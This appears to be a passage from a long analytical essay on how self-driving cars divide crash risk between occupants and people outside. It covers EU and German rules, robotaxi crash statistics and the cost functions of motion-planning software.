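Another sentence in the decree matters more for the barrier. It requires a self-driving car to avoid collisions with outsiders if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving in a way that endangers neither other people nor its own occupants. Hitting the barrier endangers the occupant in both versions, so this sentence doesn't require the car to swerve in either. If "endangers" meant any added risk, the car would never have to accept even a 0.01-percentage-point increase in its occupant's risk to spare a pedestrian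 a 20% risk. That would come close to absolute occupant priority, which the ministry surely didn't want, so the word presumably means a substantial danger.

The decree also requires the car to weigh the risks to all affected interests and to choose a manoeuvre that matches the result. On the figures used here, the car would choose the barrier in version one and braking in version two. The most plausible reading of the decree as a whole is therefore that the car should give everyone affected close to equal weight, though it is somewhat unclear how much danger it may impose on its occupant. Parliament last amended the decree in May 2026, and the Mercedes rule is still in it.

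### The EU rule

In August 2022 the EU adopted a similar rule for approving fully automated vehicles, in the part of Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) that covers emergencies. Under point 2.1.1.1, when there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Under point 2.1.1.2, the non-subordination rule, the "protection of other human life outside the fully automated vehicle" "shall not be ..." it.

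The EU rule is broader than the German one, since it doesn't depend on who was under threat at the start. It therefore covers both versions of the barrier case.

The non-subordination rule was a late addition. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a working draft from July 2021 with comments from governments and companies, required manufacturers to minimise risks to occupants and other road users but had no rule about which group comes first. It also required a car to avoid any crash that it could safely avoid "without causing another one". Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, objected that this was ambiguous when a car can't avoid hitting a pedestrian without risking a collision from behind. The final regulation dropped that sentence and added the non-subordination rule, in words so close to those of the German decree of two months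 earlier that the decree was probably the model.

### What "not subordinated" forbids

Any occupant weight above 1 appears to break the rule. A manufacturer could reply that "subordinated" means always coming second, so only absolute occupant priority is illegal, and a car with *w* = 2 still swerves into the barrier in version one. But when either one occupant or one person outside must die, any weight above 1, even *w* = 1.01, makes the car save the occupant every time, which is hard to describe as anything other than ranking outsiders second.

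On this reading the rule also excludes several milder forms of priority. A car that broke ties in its passenger's favour would put outsiders second whenever the scores were equal, so even the modest duty a robotaxi company might owe its passengers would have to give way. A cap on the extra risk an occupant must accept would also break the rule, at least where it made the car brake towards ten pedestrians to spare one passenger. The hardest case is a weight of 2 that engineers put in the code only to correct for poor estimates of outsiders' risk. Because the rule concerns how well the car protects people, not the number in its code, the manufacturer would have a reasonable defence but would have to prove that the correction was accurate.

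Point 2.1.1.2 stops manufacturers from putting outsiders below occupants. Taken alone, it would still allow them to put occupants below outsiders, by setting *w* below 1 (at 0.5, for example) or even by giving outsiders absolute priority. A manufacturer that accepted Kauppinen's argument could therefore act on it without breaking the rule.

Other parts of the regulation give occupants some protection. Point 2.1.1 requires the system to minimise risks to the safety of "the vehicle occupants and other road users". If that means minimising the total risk to everyone, a car with *w* = 0.5 violates the requirement in version two, where swerving results in 0.30 expected deaths instead of 0.201. Equal weight would then be the only setting that clearly satisfies both points. The wording allows other readings, though. Kirchmair similarly notes that whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to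 save a larger one depends on what "minimise" means.

The regulation also requires cars to be free of "unreasonable risk", but this is a weak safeguard for occupants because it compares a car's overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle. If dilemma cases are rare and self-driving cars crash much less than human drivers, a car could give its occupants little protection in those cases and still easily meet the requirement.

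Under point 2.1.2, manufacturers should take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are. A planner that estimates injury separately for pedestrians and for people in vehicles already does this at *w* = 1, because it counts the same impact as more harmful to a pedestrian. Any extra weight for outsiders would be optional at most. Taking account of vulnerability also conflicts somewhat with the ban on using personal characteristics. An 80-year-old is more likely to die from a given impact than a 30-year-old, so a planner with a perfectly accurate harm model would give more priority to avoiding the older person. The regulation seems to forbid this, so an approved planner must deliberately use slightly inaccurate risk estimates for some people.

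### How an authority could check

Manufacturers have had little official help with these questions. The EU's in-house research service published a guide, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), but it doesn't explain the part of Annex II that contains the rule. A supplement on testing, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), doesn't explain it either. An earlier supplement dealt with safety management and remote operation. Since the guide is voluntary, a national authority or a court could adopt its own reading of "subordinated".

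Overall safety figures can't show whether a car obeys the rule. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable target, and Ciuffo and colleagues explain in their 2024 guide that this counts all road users involved in an accident together. If conflicts between the safety of occupants and that of other road users are rare enough, a car that strongly favoured its occupants could meet the target comfortably.

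Crash tests would help only if the authority picked the right scenario. Version two can't reveal occupant priority, so the authority would need to test cases like version one, in which swerving is fairly but not entirely safe for the occupant. Even then, a car with *w* = 2 would pass, and catching it would take a scenario with a break-even weight between 1 and 2.

The better method is to inspect the software. According to the 2025 supplement by Ciuffo and colleagues, manufacturers must analyse how the system makes decisions, including in emergency manoeuvres, and keep the analysis open to inspection. The approval authority then makes spot checks. If a planner has an explicit cost function, an inspector could read the weight directly, but would also have to check the harm model for errors that favour one side.

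The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, mostly to deal with cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does not change Annex II, so the non-subordination rule still applies as adopted. The amendment adds a stricter duty for self-parking cars. At speeds of up to 30 km/h, they must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Many of these cars will have no occupants to favour.

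The amendment also explains why the rule has had little practical effect so far. Since 2022, manufacturers have been allowed to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The 2026 changes begin to lift that limit, but only for automated parking. Apart from parking, the regulation covers vehicles that work within a set area or along a fixed route, such as robotaxis and shuttles. It doesn't yet cover private cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

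### Britain and the United States

Britain has chosen a more general standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads in Great Britain to become safer overall. The Act has no equivalent of the non-subordination rule. A car that mildly favoured its occupants could meet both aims, unless ministers used the statement to rule it out. The EU rule may still apply to vehicles approved for use in Northern Ireland, because the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* lists the 2022 regulation among EU laws within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol.

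Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither the US federal government nor any state had regulated dilemma cases. Arizona's 2021 law, typical of what states had passed instead, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and, if its driving system fails, to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It provides no rule for choosing between two dangerous paths when the system is working.

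Kirchmair thinks governments shouldn't leave this choice to manufacturers, who have no right to decide between lives and little commercial reason to raise the subject. He also argues that general principles aren't enough, because software must be programmed with numerical values. Under rules like those he found in America, a company could adopt the policy von Hugo described without breaking any specific traffic regulation. It would learn the legal limits only if an injured pedestrian sued and persuaded a court that the design was defective.

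## Should cars avoid weighing lives at all?

Kirchmair wants lawmakers to give manufacturers numbers for comparing one person's risk with another's, but many engineers think a car should never make that comparison. They think it should obey traffic law, keep a safe distance and brake when someone gets in the way. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, developed a detailed version of this view with colleagues at Ford. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that a century of traffic codes, appeal rulings and jury instructions already amounts to a social contract between road users.

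Under this contract, a car owes care to everyone on the road, including people who break the rules. It must follow traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision, so it may cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If somebody runs a red light in front of it, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, but "without dragging anybody else into it". These duties don't depend on how many people are on each side or how badly each might be hurt.

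Software can follow such rules while knowing very little about people. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye published a set called responsibility-sensitive safety, which gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle as:

gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle in front, *t* is the car's reaction time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The car then brakes at *b* or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than *B*. If both are travelling at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 23 metres, whether the vehicle in front is a school bus or an empty van.

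If everyone followed such rules, vehicles would never collide with each other. Gerdes accepts that the rules don't cover collisions that somebody else has made unavoidable, and that the car will still do something when one happens. His rule about not involving anyone else is meant to cover those collisions.

### The case for not comparing

The rule is attractive mainly because it lets people know in advance what cars will do. Drivers who stay in their lane and obey the signals need not fear that a self-driving car will swerve into them because it has calculated that a cyclist would be hurt more. Gerdes thinks such a swerve would be hard to justify even if the calculation were right. He doubts it would be, because nobody can predict how other road users will react or what a particular impact will do. He also expects that a manufacturer would face significant liability if its car killed one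 person to save five.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases concern one person's moral judgement, but a society whose members deeply disagree needs a political settlement. His point supports the view that cars should never weigh lives, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. Traffic law is already a political settlement, which legislatures made and can change, but no legislature has ever voted on how much weight a car should give its occupants' lives.

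The rule is less neutral than it looks, though, because its result in the barrier case depends on whether the occupant counts as "anybody else". If the occupant does count, the car brakes in both versions. In version one, braking would kill about four times as many people as swerving, and a car with a strong occupant priority would also brake. If the occupant doesn't count, the car swerves in both versions, which looks like absolute outsider priority. Gerdes seems to favour braking, since he calls cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number "unpalatable".

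Supporters of braking in lane can reply that it doesn't redirect danger towards anyone, but they still need a reason to accept the extra deaths. They usually say that dilemma cases almost never occur, that software couldn't recognise one in time, or that traffic law already settles who should bear the risk. These claims are independent, and different evidence would refute each.

### Do dilemma cases almost never occur?

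David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, takes the strongest position. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he calls the trolley problem a myth and says that, in theory, a self-driving car would always be able to prevent an accident. The French motoring site responds with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

Taken literally, Twohig's claim is false, because a car waiting at a red light can do very little about a driver who isn't looking. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.

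But these crashes support a weaker version of the claim, because a car that can't prevent a crash often can't choose who gets hurt either. Himmelreich makes the same point about trolley cases. If a car's systems fail completely, it has no control over whom it hits. A working car at low speed has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure its passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill them. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may not have time to steer.

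By this argument, a car is very unlikely to face a choice between two certain deaths. It could still face version one of the barrier case, where it has some control and the two people face unequal risks, and where a high occupant weight changes the result. Milder conflicts also appear in the crash reports. Six of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while a Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Stopping protected the people ahead but exposed anyone in the Waymo to the traffic behind.

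Trolley cases could be rare and still happen many times a year. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reports Samuel Schwartz's calculation, which starts from an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. Himmelreich rejects the argument from rarity on the similar ground that such cases are bound to happen eventually and the car will have to do something.

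No fleet has driven far enough to test a rate that low. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if they had met no dilemma cases, one could be 95% confident only that such cases arise less than once in about 90 million miles. At that rate, the world's traffic would produce about 130,000 a year. A company could get better evidence by searching its logs for moments when every available manoeuvre carried, say, at least a 1% risk of seriously injuring someone. Finding a few hundred such moments in the miles already driven would refute the claim that they almost never occur.

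### What the robotaxi records show

Crash records can, however, show how many people robotaxis hurt. Waymo reports that over those 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

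The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts them for the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. It doesn't correct for underreporting of serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage. The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows that the cars do better than the average driver but doesn't establish whether they do better than a careful one. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied a similar method to 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

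For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower to almost four times as high. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison for other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

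Nobody can yet say how many of the serious injuries were to occupants and how many were to people outside the car. The federal reporting rule requires only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt or where they were. Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes by type gives a partial answer.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
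| Car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Car and cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Car and motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Two vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The person injured is usually outside the car in crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and inside it in single-vehicle crashes. Both groups of people seem to have benefited a great deal. The single-vehicle figures somewhat overstate Waymo's advantage, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty.

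Passengers can also injure people outside the car in a way unrelated to the planner. In an earlier review of 45 serious crashes, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* counted seven that caused significant injuries. In two of the seven, a passenger opened a door into the path of someone going past.

### Why crash records don't reveal the occupant weight

Airbag data could give the impression that Waymo's cars favour their occupants. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less frequent than the equivalent crashes in human-driven cars, at 0.05 per million miles instead of 1.06. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less frequent, at 0.29 instead of 1.61. By subtraction, crashes that set off only somebody else's airbag were just 56% or so less frequent, at about 0.24 instead of 0.55.

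Rear-end crashes probably explain most of the gap. In these crashes, the front airbags may go off in the rear vehicle but usually don't in the one it hits. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A fleet that drove well and gave everyone equal weight would therefore have a record like this too.

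The weight a car gives its occupants' lives can't have affected crashes in which the car was empty. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary federal report, the car had just dropped off its passenger and was empty.

Even for occupied cars, a crash report describes the path the car took, not the ones the planner rejected. The whole record contains only about three serious crashes, too few to detect a setting that changed the outcome of one in ten. A more direct test would be to replay the same emergency in simulation, once with a passenger and once without. If the car swerved only when empty, the software would be giving some weight to the car's occupants, and engineers could estimate how much by varying the danger of the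 swerve.

Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, points out that some people say "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that were the robotaxi's fault. In 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona died after running into the back of a Waymo and being hit by another car. Someone who thinks traffic law settles who should bear the risk may want to leave out such deaths. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, which makes it more useful for judging how much harm its cars are involved in.

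### Could software recognise a dilemma in time?

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that dilemmas would be rare, hard for a car to detect and hard to act on. Rarity strengthens their point about detection, because when an event is very rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose that situations like version one of the barrier case arise once in 100 million miles, and that a detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm once in a million miles. For each real dilemma there would be 100 false alarms, in which braking would have been enough. If the car swerved into the barrier at every alarm, about five occupants would die in the false alarms and about 0.15 deaths would be prevented in the real case, so a car with no detector would be far safer.

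This is a good reason not to give cars a special dilemma mode, but a planner can weigh risks without one. It can treat the chance that braking will fail as one more probability, *q*. At equal weight, the scores in version one are then:

- brake: 0.20*q* + 0.001
- swerve: 0.05

The car swerves only if *q* is above about 0.25. After an alarm from the detector just described, *q* would be about 0.01, so the car would brake. A planner that weighs lives can therefore account for its own uncertainty, and will usually act as it would under the no-weighing rule.

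It does need a reasonably accurate *q*, and supporters of the rule can fairly doubt that it has one. Engineers could answer them with tests showing, for example, that braking failed in about a quarter of the emergencies where the software had put the chance of failure at 25%. Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough data, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulators and test tracks. If the software's estimates there were accurate and came quickly enough for the car to act on them, that would refute the claim that software can't recognise these cases in time.

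### Does traffic law already assign the risk?

Gerdes wants a car to resolve a traffic conflict with the person who caused the conflict. This works well when someone runs a red light. The software also doesn't have to judge blame as a court would, because a car that stays out of space it has no right to enter will rarely endanger people who are obeying the law.

The rule gives less guidance when nobody has broken it, as in Gerdes's own examples of mechanical failure, a falling tree and a sinkhole. If a tree comes down in front of the car, with a cyclist on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, there is no rule-breaker to resolve the conflict with. The claim that traffic law already assigns the risk would be false if such cases made up a large share of serious conflicts, or if courts disagreed about what a careful driver should have done.

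The permission to break traffic law also needs a threshold. A car may cross the yellow line to give a cyclist room if no vehicle is coming within a set distance, which might be 100 metres or 300. A longer distance protects oncoming drivers but fewer cyclists. Ordinary driving involves many choices like this, which divide risk between people even if nobody describes them as weighing lives.

If the car treats the ban on involving others as absolute, it must not scrape a parked van with someone inside, even when this is the only way to avoid killing a cyclist who ran a red light. The car would then be ranking people by their legal position, with no limit on how much the lowest-ranked person may lose. Many drivers would scrape the van, and it is hard to believe that the social contract forbids this.

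Following the law may even lead cars to weigh lives in ways that nobody would defend openly. Himmelreich notes that American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its expected costs level would therefore have reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

Gerdes's argument draws mainly on American traffic law, and it is strongest where lawmakers haven't required anything else. But the German decree requires a car to weigh the risks to all affected interests, so a car that didn't compare them might not be approved there.

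### Passengers in a car that will not drive on

Occupants and outsiders can also come into conflict when someone blocks a robotaxi on purpose. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a man in San Francisco had attacked a Waymo carrying a passenger named Fulop and two others, shouting at them for giving money to a robot. Fulop thought the man would have broken a window if he had kept hammering on the same one, according to Global Community Weekly's *Trapped inside a self-driving car*, which draws on the *Times* report. The passengers phoned Waymo, whose staff told them to stay in the car. Briefly's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* reports that the car drove off by itself once the man had stepped far enough away, and that the police arrived later.

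Similar incidents had happened before. Hoodline (2026) lists several from 2024, including one in which a man covered a robotaxi's sensors while passengers were inside and another in which vandals spray-painted a car with three women in it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 854* describes two men who stood in front of a Waymo and demanded its passenger's contact details until the company's support staff stepped in. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, a man tried the door of a car waiting at a traffic light, then pulled out a knife and waved it before walking away.

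The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) interviewed four passengers who had felt harassed or threatened. People followed one of them, Stephanie, as her Waymo drove her home, and she didn't know how to change its route. A dispatcher told her the police couldn't send a car to a moving vehicle. A button that redirected the car to a police station would have helped her without endangering anyone, so her safety didn't conflict with that of people outside the car.

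Fulop's case does involve one. According to Hoodline's summary of the *Times* report, Waymo said that its policy as of March 2026 was not to remotely tell a car to leave while someone was standing nearby, and that passengers couldn't climb into the driver's seat and take over. The attackers benefit from the same predictability that makes the no-weighing rule attractive, which largely fits the argument about people stepping into the road on purpose.

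Invented figures can illustrate how strict the policy is. Suppose waiting gives a passenger a 1% risk of death from the attacker, while creeping forward at walking pace gives the attacker a 0.1% risk of death. If both lives have equal weight, waiting scores 0.01 and leaving scores 0.001, so the car should leave. It would stay only if the occupant weight were below 0.1. Yet in version one of the barrier case, a rule of simply braking for people gave the same result as an occupant weight above 4.1. A single rule can therefore strongly favour occupants in one situation and outsiders in another, even though nobody chose either priority.

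Gerdes allows a car to break traffic law only to avoid a collision, so under his proposal a car with a knifeman at its window would have to wait for a green light. In most legal systems, a human driver threatened with a weapon may use proportionate force to escape, and few people would blame the driver for going through a red light if the junction was clear. If the standard is what people already accept from one another on the road, Gerdes's rule seems too strict.

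Waymo could relax its policy without letting cars push through crowds. Its staff could authorise a car to reverse or pass through a red light when cameras showed the way was clear. This would help in the knife case, but not when attackers surround the car. Waymo would then have to weigh the danger to a passenger against the danger to the people in front, some of whom may be bystanders or children, before letting the car creep forward.

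## How motion-planning software divides risk

A company can forbid its cars to weigh one life against another in an emergency, but it still has to decide where in the lane they drive. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a self-driving car with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the car keeps closer to the cyclist, a small mistake by the car or the cyclist is more likely to injure the cyclist. If it keeps closer to the lorry, its occupant is in more danger, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Every sensible position in the lane is fairly safe, so this isn't a dilemma case, but the car's position still affects each person's risk.

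In papers from 2014 and 2016, Noah Goodall argued for treating automated driving as risk management. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2019) call the resulting dilemma a "statistical trolley problem". Almost every journey will end safely wherever the car positions itself on the road, but over billions of kilometres a fleet that keeps slightly closer to cyclists will kill more of them and fewer of its own passengers.

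Some invented figures show what an occupant weight does here. Suppose that with the car in the middle of its lane, each pass carries a risk of death of 4 in a billion for the occupant and the same for the cyclist. Suppose also that each risk halves with every extra 20 cm of room and doubles with every 20 cm less. If the car moves *x* centimetres towards the cyclist, its score (in billionths) is:

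score = *w* × 4 × 2^(−*x*/20) + 4 × 2^(*x*/20)

The score is lowest when *x* is 10 × log₂ *w*, so each doubling of the weight moves the car 10 cm closer to the cyclist.

| Occupant weight | Position in lane | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Deaths per billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 cm towards the lorry | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | middle | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 cm towards the cyclist | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
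| 4 | 20 cm towards the cyclist | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

In the barrier case, raising the weight from 1 to 2 didn't change which path was chosen, because there were only two paths and their scores were far apart. Within a lane, the car can take any position, so every change in the weight shifts some risk from one person to the other. A minimum passing distance, such as the 1.5 metres that German law requires in towns, limits how close the car may come but doesn't determine where it should drive when there is more room.

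### How the 2023 planner estimates risk

In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that was designed to control choices of this kind. For each candidate path, the software first estimates how likely a collision is. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user over the next few seconds, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner then calculates the chance that the car and each road user will occupy the same space at each moment. This calculation allows only for errors in the predictions, not for a pedestrian the sensors missed or for imprecise steering. The chance of a collision is hardly ever zero, so a car that could move only when it was zero would almost never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

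The harm from each possible collision comes from an S-shaped curve:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × change of speed − *c*_area))

The last of the three fitted constants depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Harm stays near 0 at low speeds, rises steeply and then levels off near 1. The curve tracks the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse, so a crash that will almost certainly break someone's pelvis gets nearly the same score as one that will almost certainly kill them. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this measure because they didn't want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But if serious injuries to pedestrians are more often fatal than serious injuries to people in cars, the curve understates the harm to pedestrians, which would have the same effect as giving occupants slight priority.

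For each road user, the planner keeps the highest risk at any moment along the path.

### How it counts the car's own occupants

The planner then combines the risks into a cost:

cost = *B* × average risk + *E* × average difference in risk between road users + *M* × worst possible harm − allowance for responsibility

Somebody has to choose the weights *B*, *E* and *M*. The first term weighs everyone's risk equally, so by itself it gives occupants a weight of 1. The second penalises unequal risks. The third counts only the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

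The second term gives more weight to the risk of whoever is in more danger, so the planner has no fixed occupant weight, though this isn't obvious from the code. If only the first two terms matter, the formula multiplies the risk of the person in most danger by *B* + 2*E* and that of the person in least danger by *B* − 2*E* (both divided by the number of road users). Geisslinger later set *B* to 0.53 and *E* to 0.12, using the average answers in an online survey of 247 people, most of them young German men. With these values, the effective occupant weight is 0.29 / 0.77, or about 0.38, when the occupant is the safest person in the scene, as is usual next to a cyclist. It is about 2.7 when the occupant is in the most danger.

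In the 2023 tests all the principles had equal weights, which makes *B* − 2*E* negative. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a 2% risk and the occupant none, while another gives both a 2% risk. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 3 for the first path (an average of 1 plus a difference of 2) and 2 for the second. Unless another term outweighs this gap, the planner picks the second path, which endangers the occupant without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The problem can't arise with the survey's weights, because *E* is less than half of *B*. Tolksdorf and colleagues report a related criticism, that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose one another.

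The allowance for responsibility implements Kauppinen's argument about people who create risk. It slightly discounts the risk to every motor vehicle, with a larger discount for heavier vehicles. With a discount of 20%, for example, each of the car's occupants would count for 0.8 of a law-abiding pedestrian. But the allowance also discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage them from running in front of a car because it is sure to stop. If the discount for a pedestrian who crosses on red is 50%, each occupant counts for 1.6 times as much as that pedestrian. That would be hard to reconcile with the EU's non-subordination rule, which has no exception for careless pedestrians.

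The formula has one risk figure for each road user, regardless of how many people are in a vehicle. A car with four people aboard counts the same as a single pedestrian, so each occupant gets a quarter of the pedestrian's weight. An empty robotaxi also counts as one road user. An engineer could correct both problems by multiplying each vehicle's risk by the number of people inside, at least for the planner's own car, where seat sensors can count them.

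### What changed in the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They also ran a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same and greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with the survey's weights and adds up the harm from every simulated crash, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

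| Planner | Harm to the car's own occupants | Harm to outsiders | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Ethical (three principles) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Standard (no risk term) | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

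Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles (outsiders minus pedestrians and cyclists) rose by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23. Geisslinger describes the change as shifting harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car itself, but most of the harm that moved went to third parties who had no say in how the planner was set.

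The planner that only minimised average risk did best overall. Compared with the selfish planner, it increased harm to occupants by 0.35 and reduced harm to outsiders by 0.99, so even someone who weighted harm to occupants 2.5 times as heavily as harm to outsiders would prefer it. The ethical planner's two extra principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 but increased total harm by 0.31.

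Leben, one of the dissertation's examiners, had called for simulations to test whether avoiding the worst harm would make crashes less deadly. The planner that only avoided the worst harm was almost as bad as one that ignored risk. Leben's own rule compares each person's chance of survival, whereas this planner ignores how likely a crash is, so the result doesn't quite test his rule.

Taking risk into account cut total harm by 46% even when the planner was selfish, whereas the choice between selfish and ethical planning changed it by only 2%. Capping acceptable risk had a much larger effect than that choice, as a limit of 1 in 100,000 lowered the ethical planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00 and hardly changed each group's share. In one scene, with the cap, the car stayed behind a slow scooter instead of overtaking it on a road full of oncoming lorries.

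These figures can't predict casualties on real roads. Many of the scenes were so hard that the winning entries in a 2023 planning competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of them. The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never braked for the car, so the researchers couldn't test the allowance for responsibility. Differences of less than 1 on this scale may come from a handful of crashes. TUM (2023) said tests on public roads with its EDGAR research vehicle would follow.

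### Seeing the risk from the other car

The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues published in February 2026 estimates how uncertain each other road user is about the self-driving car's next move, and includes that uncertainty in that person's risk. Earlier planners estimated everyone's risk from what the self-driving car could see, which differs from what other people see. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead may have measured the gap accurately, while that driver didn't know it was there.

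The planner's egoistic setting gives all of the weight to the car's own side, the altruistic setting gives it none, and the collective setting gives it an equal share. As in the 2023 planner, the weights apply to vehicles rather than individual people. The team simulated 683 scenes at a T-junction, at a merge and on an American motorway. They ran each scene seven times, once in the egoistic setting and three times in each of the others, with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other drivers.

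In one left turn at the junction, the egoistic car went first, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. Across all scenes, the collective car took on slightly more risk than the egoistic one and exposed others to less. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk. It exposed the car to much more risk than the collective setting did, without consistently making others safer, and at the T-junction it left less distance to the nearest vehicle. A likely reason is that a collision usually hurts both sides, so ignoring the car's own safety removes one reason for it to keep clear of others. This is some evidence against always putting outsiders first when they are in other vehicles. It has little bearing on pedestrians, who can die in collisions that barely shake the car.

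When the software counted other drivers' uncertainty, the car sped up and merged into a narrow gap between two drivers if they had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back if they didn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as considerate, and it does protect people who haven't noticed the car, but it has the slightly awkward effect of giving attentive drivers less room than inattentive ones. The researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because software can't yet estimate them well.

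### A car that learned to drive

Li and Okhrin's August 2025 system, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning. Its neural network is trained in a simulator and gradually adopts whatever behaviour earns the most reward, rather than scoring a list of paths by a formula. It earns rewards for progress, speed and smoothness, and accumulates a separate risk score, which training tries to keep below a fixed limit. In ethical mode, this score combines average risk, inequality and worst harm, as in the Munich planner, and treats every road user alike. In selfish mode, it includes only the car's own risk. A standard mode has no risk score.

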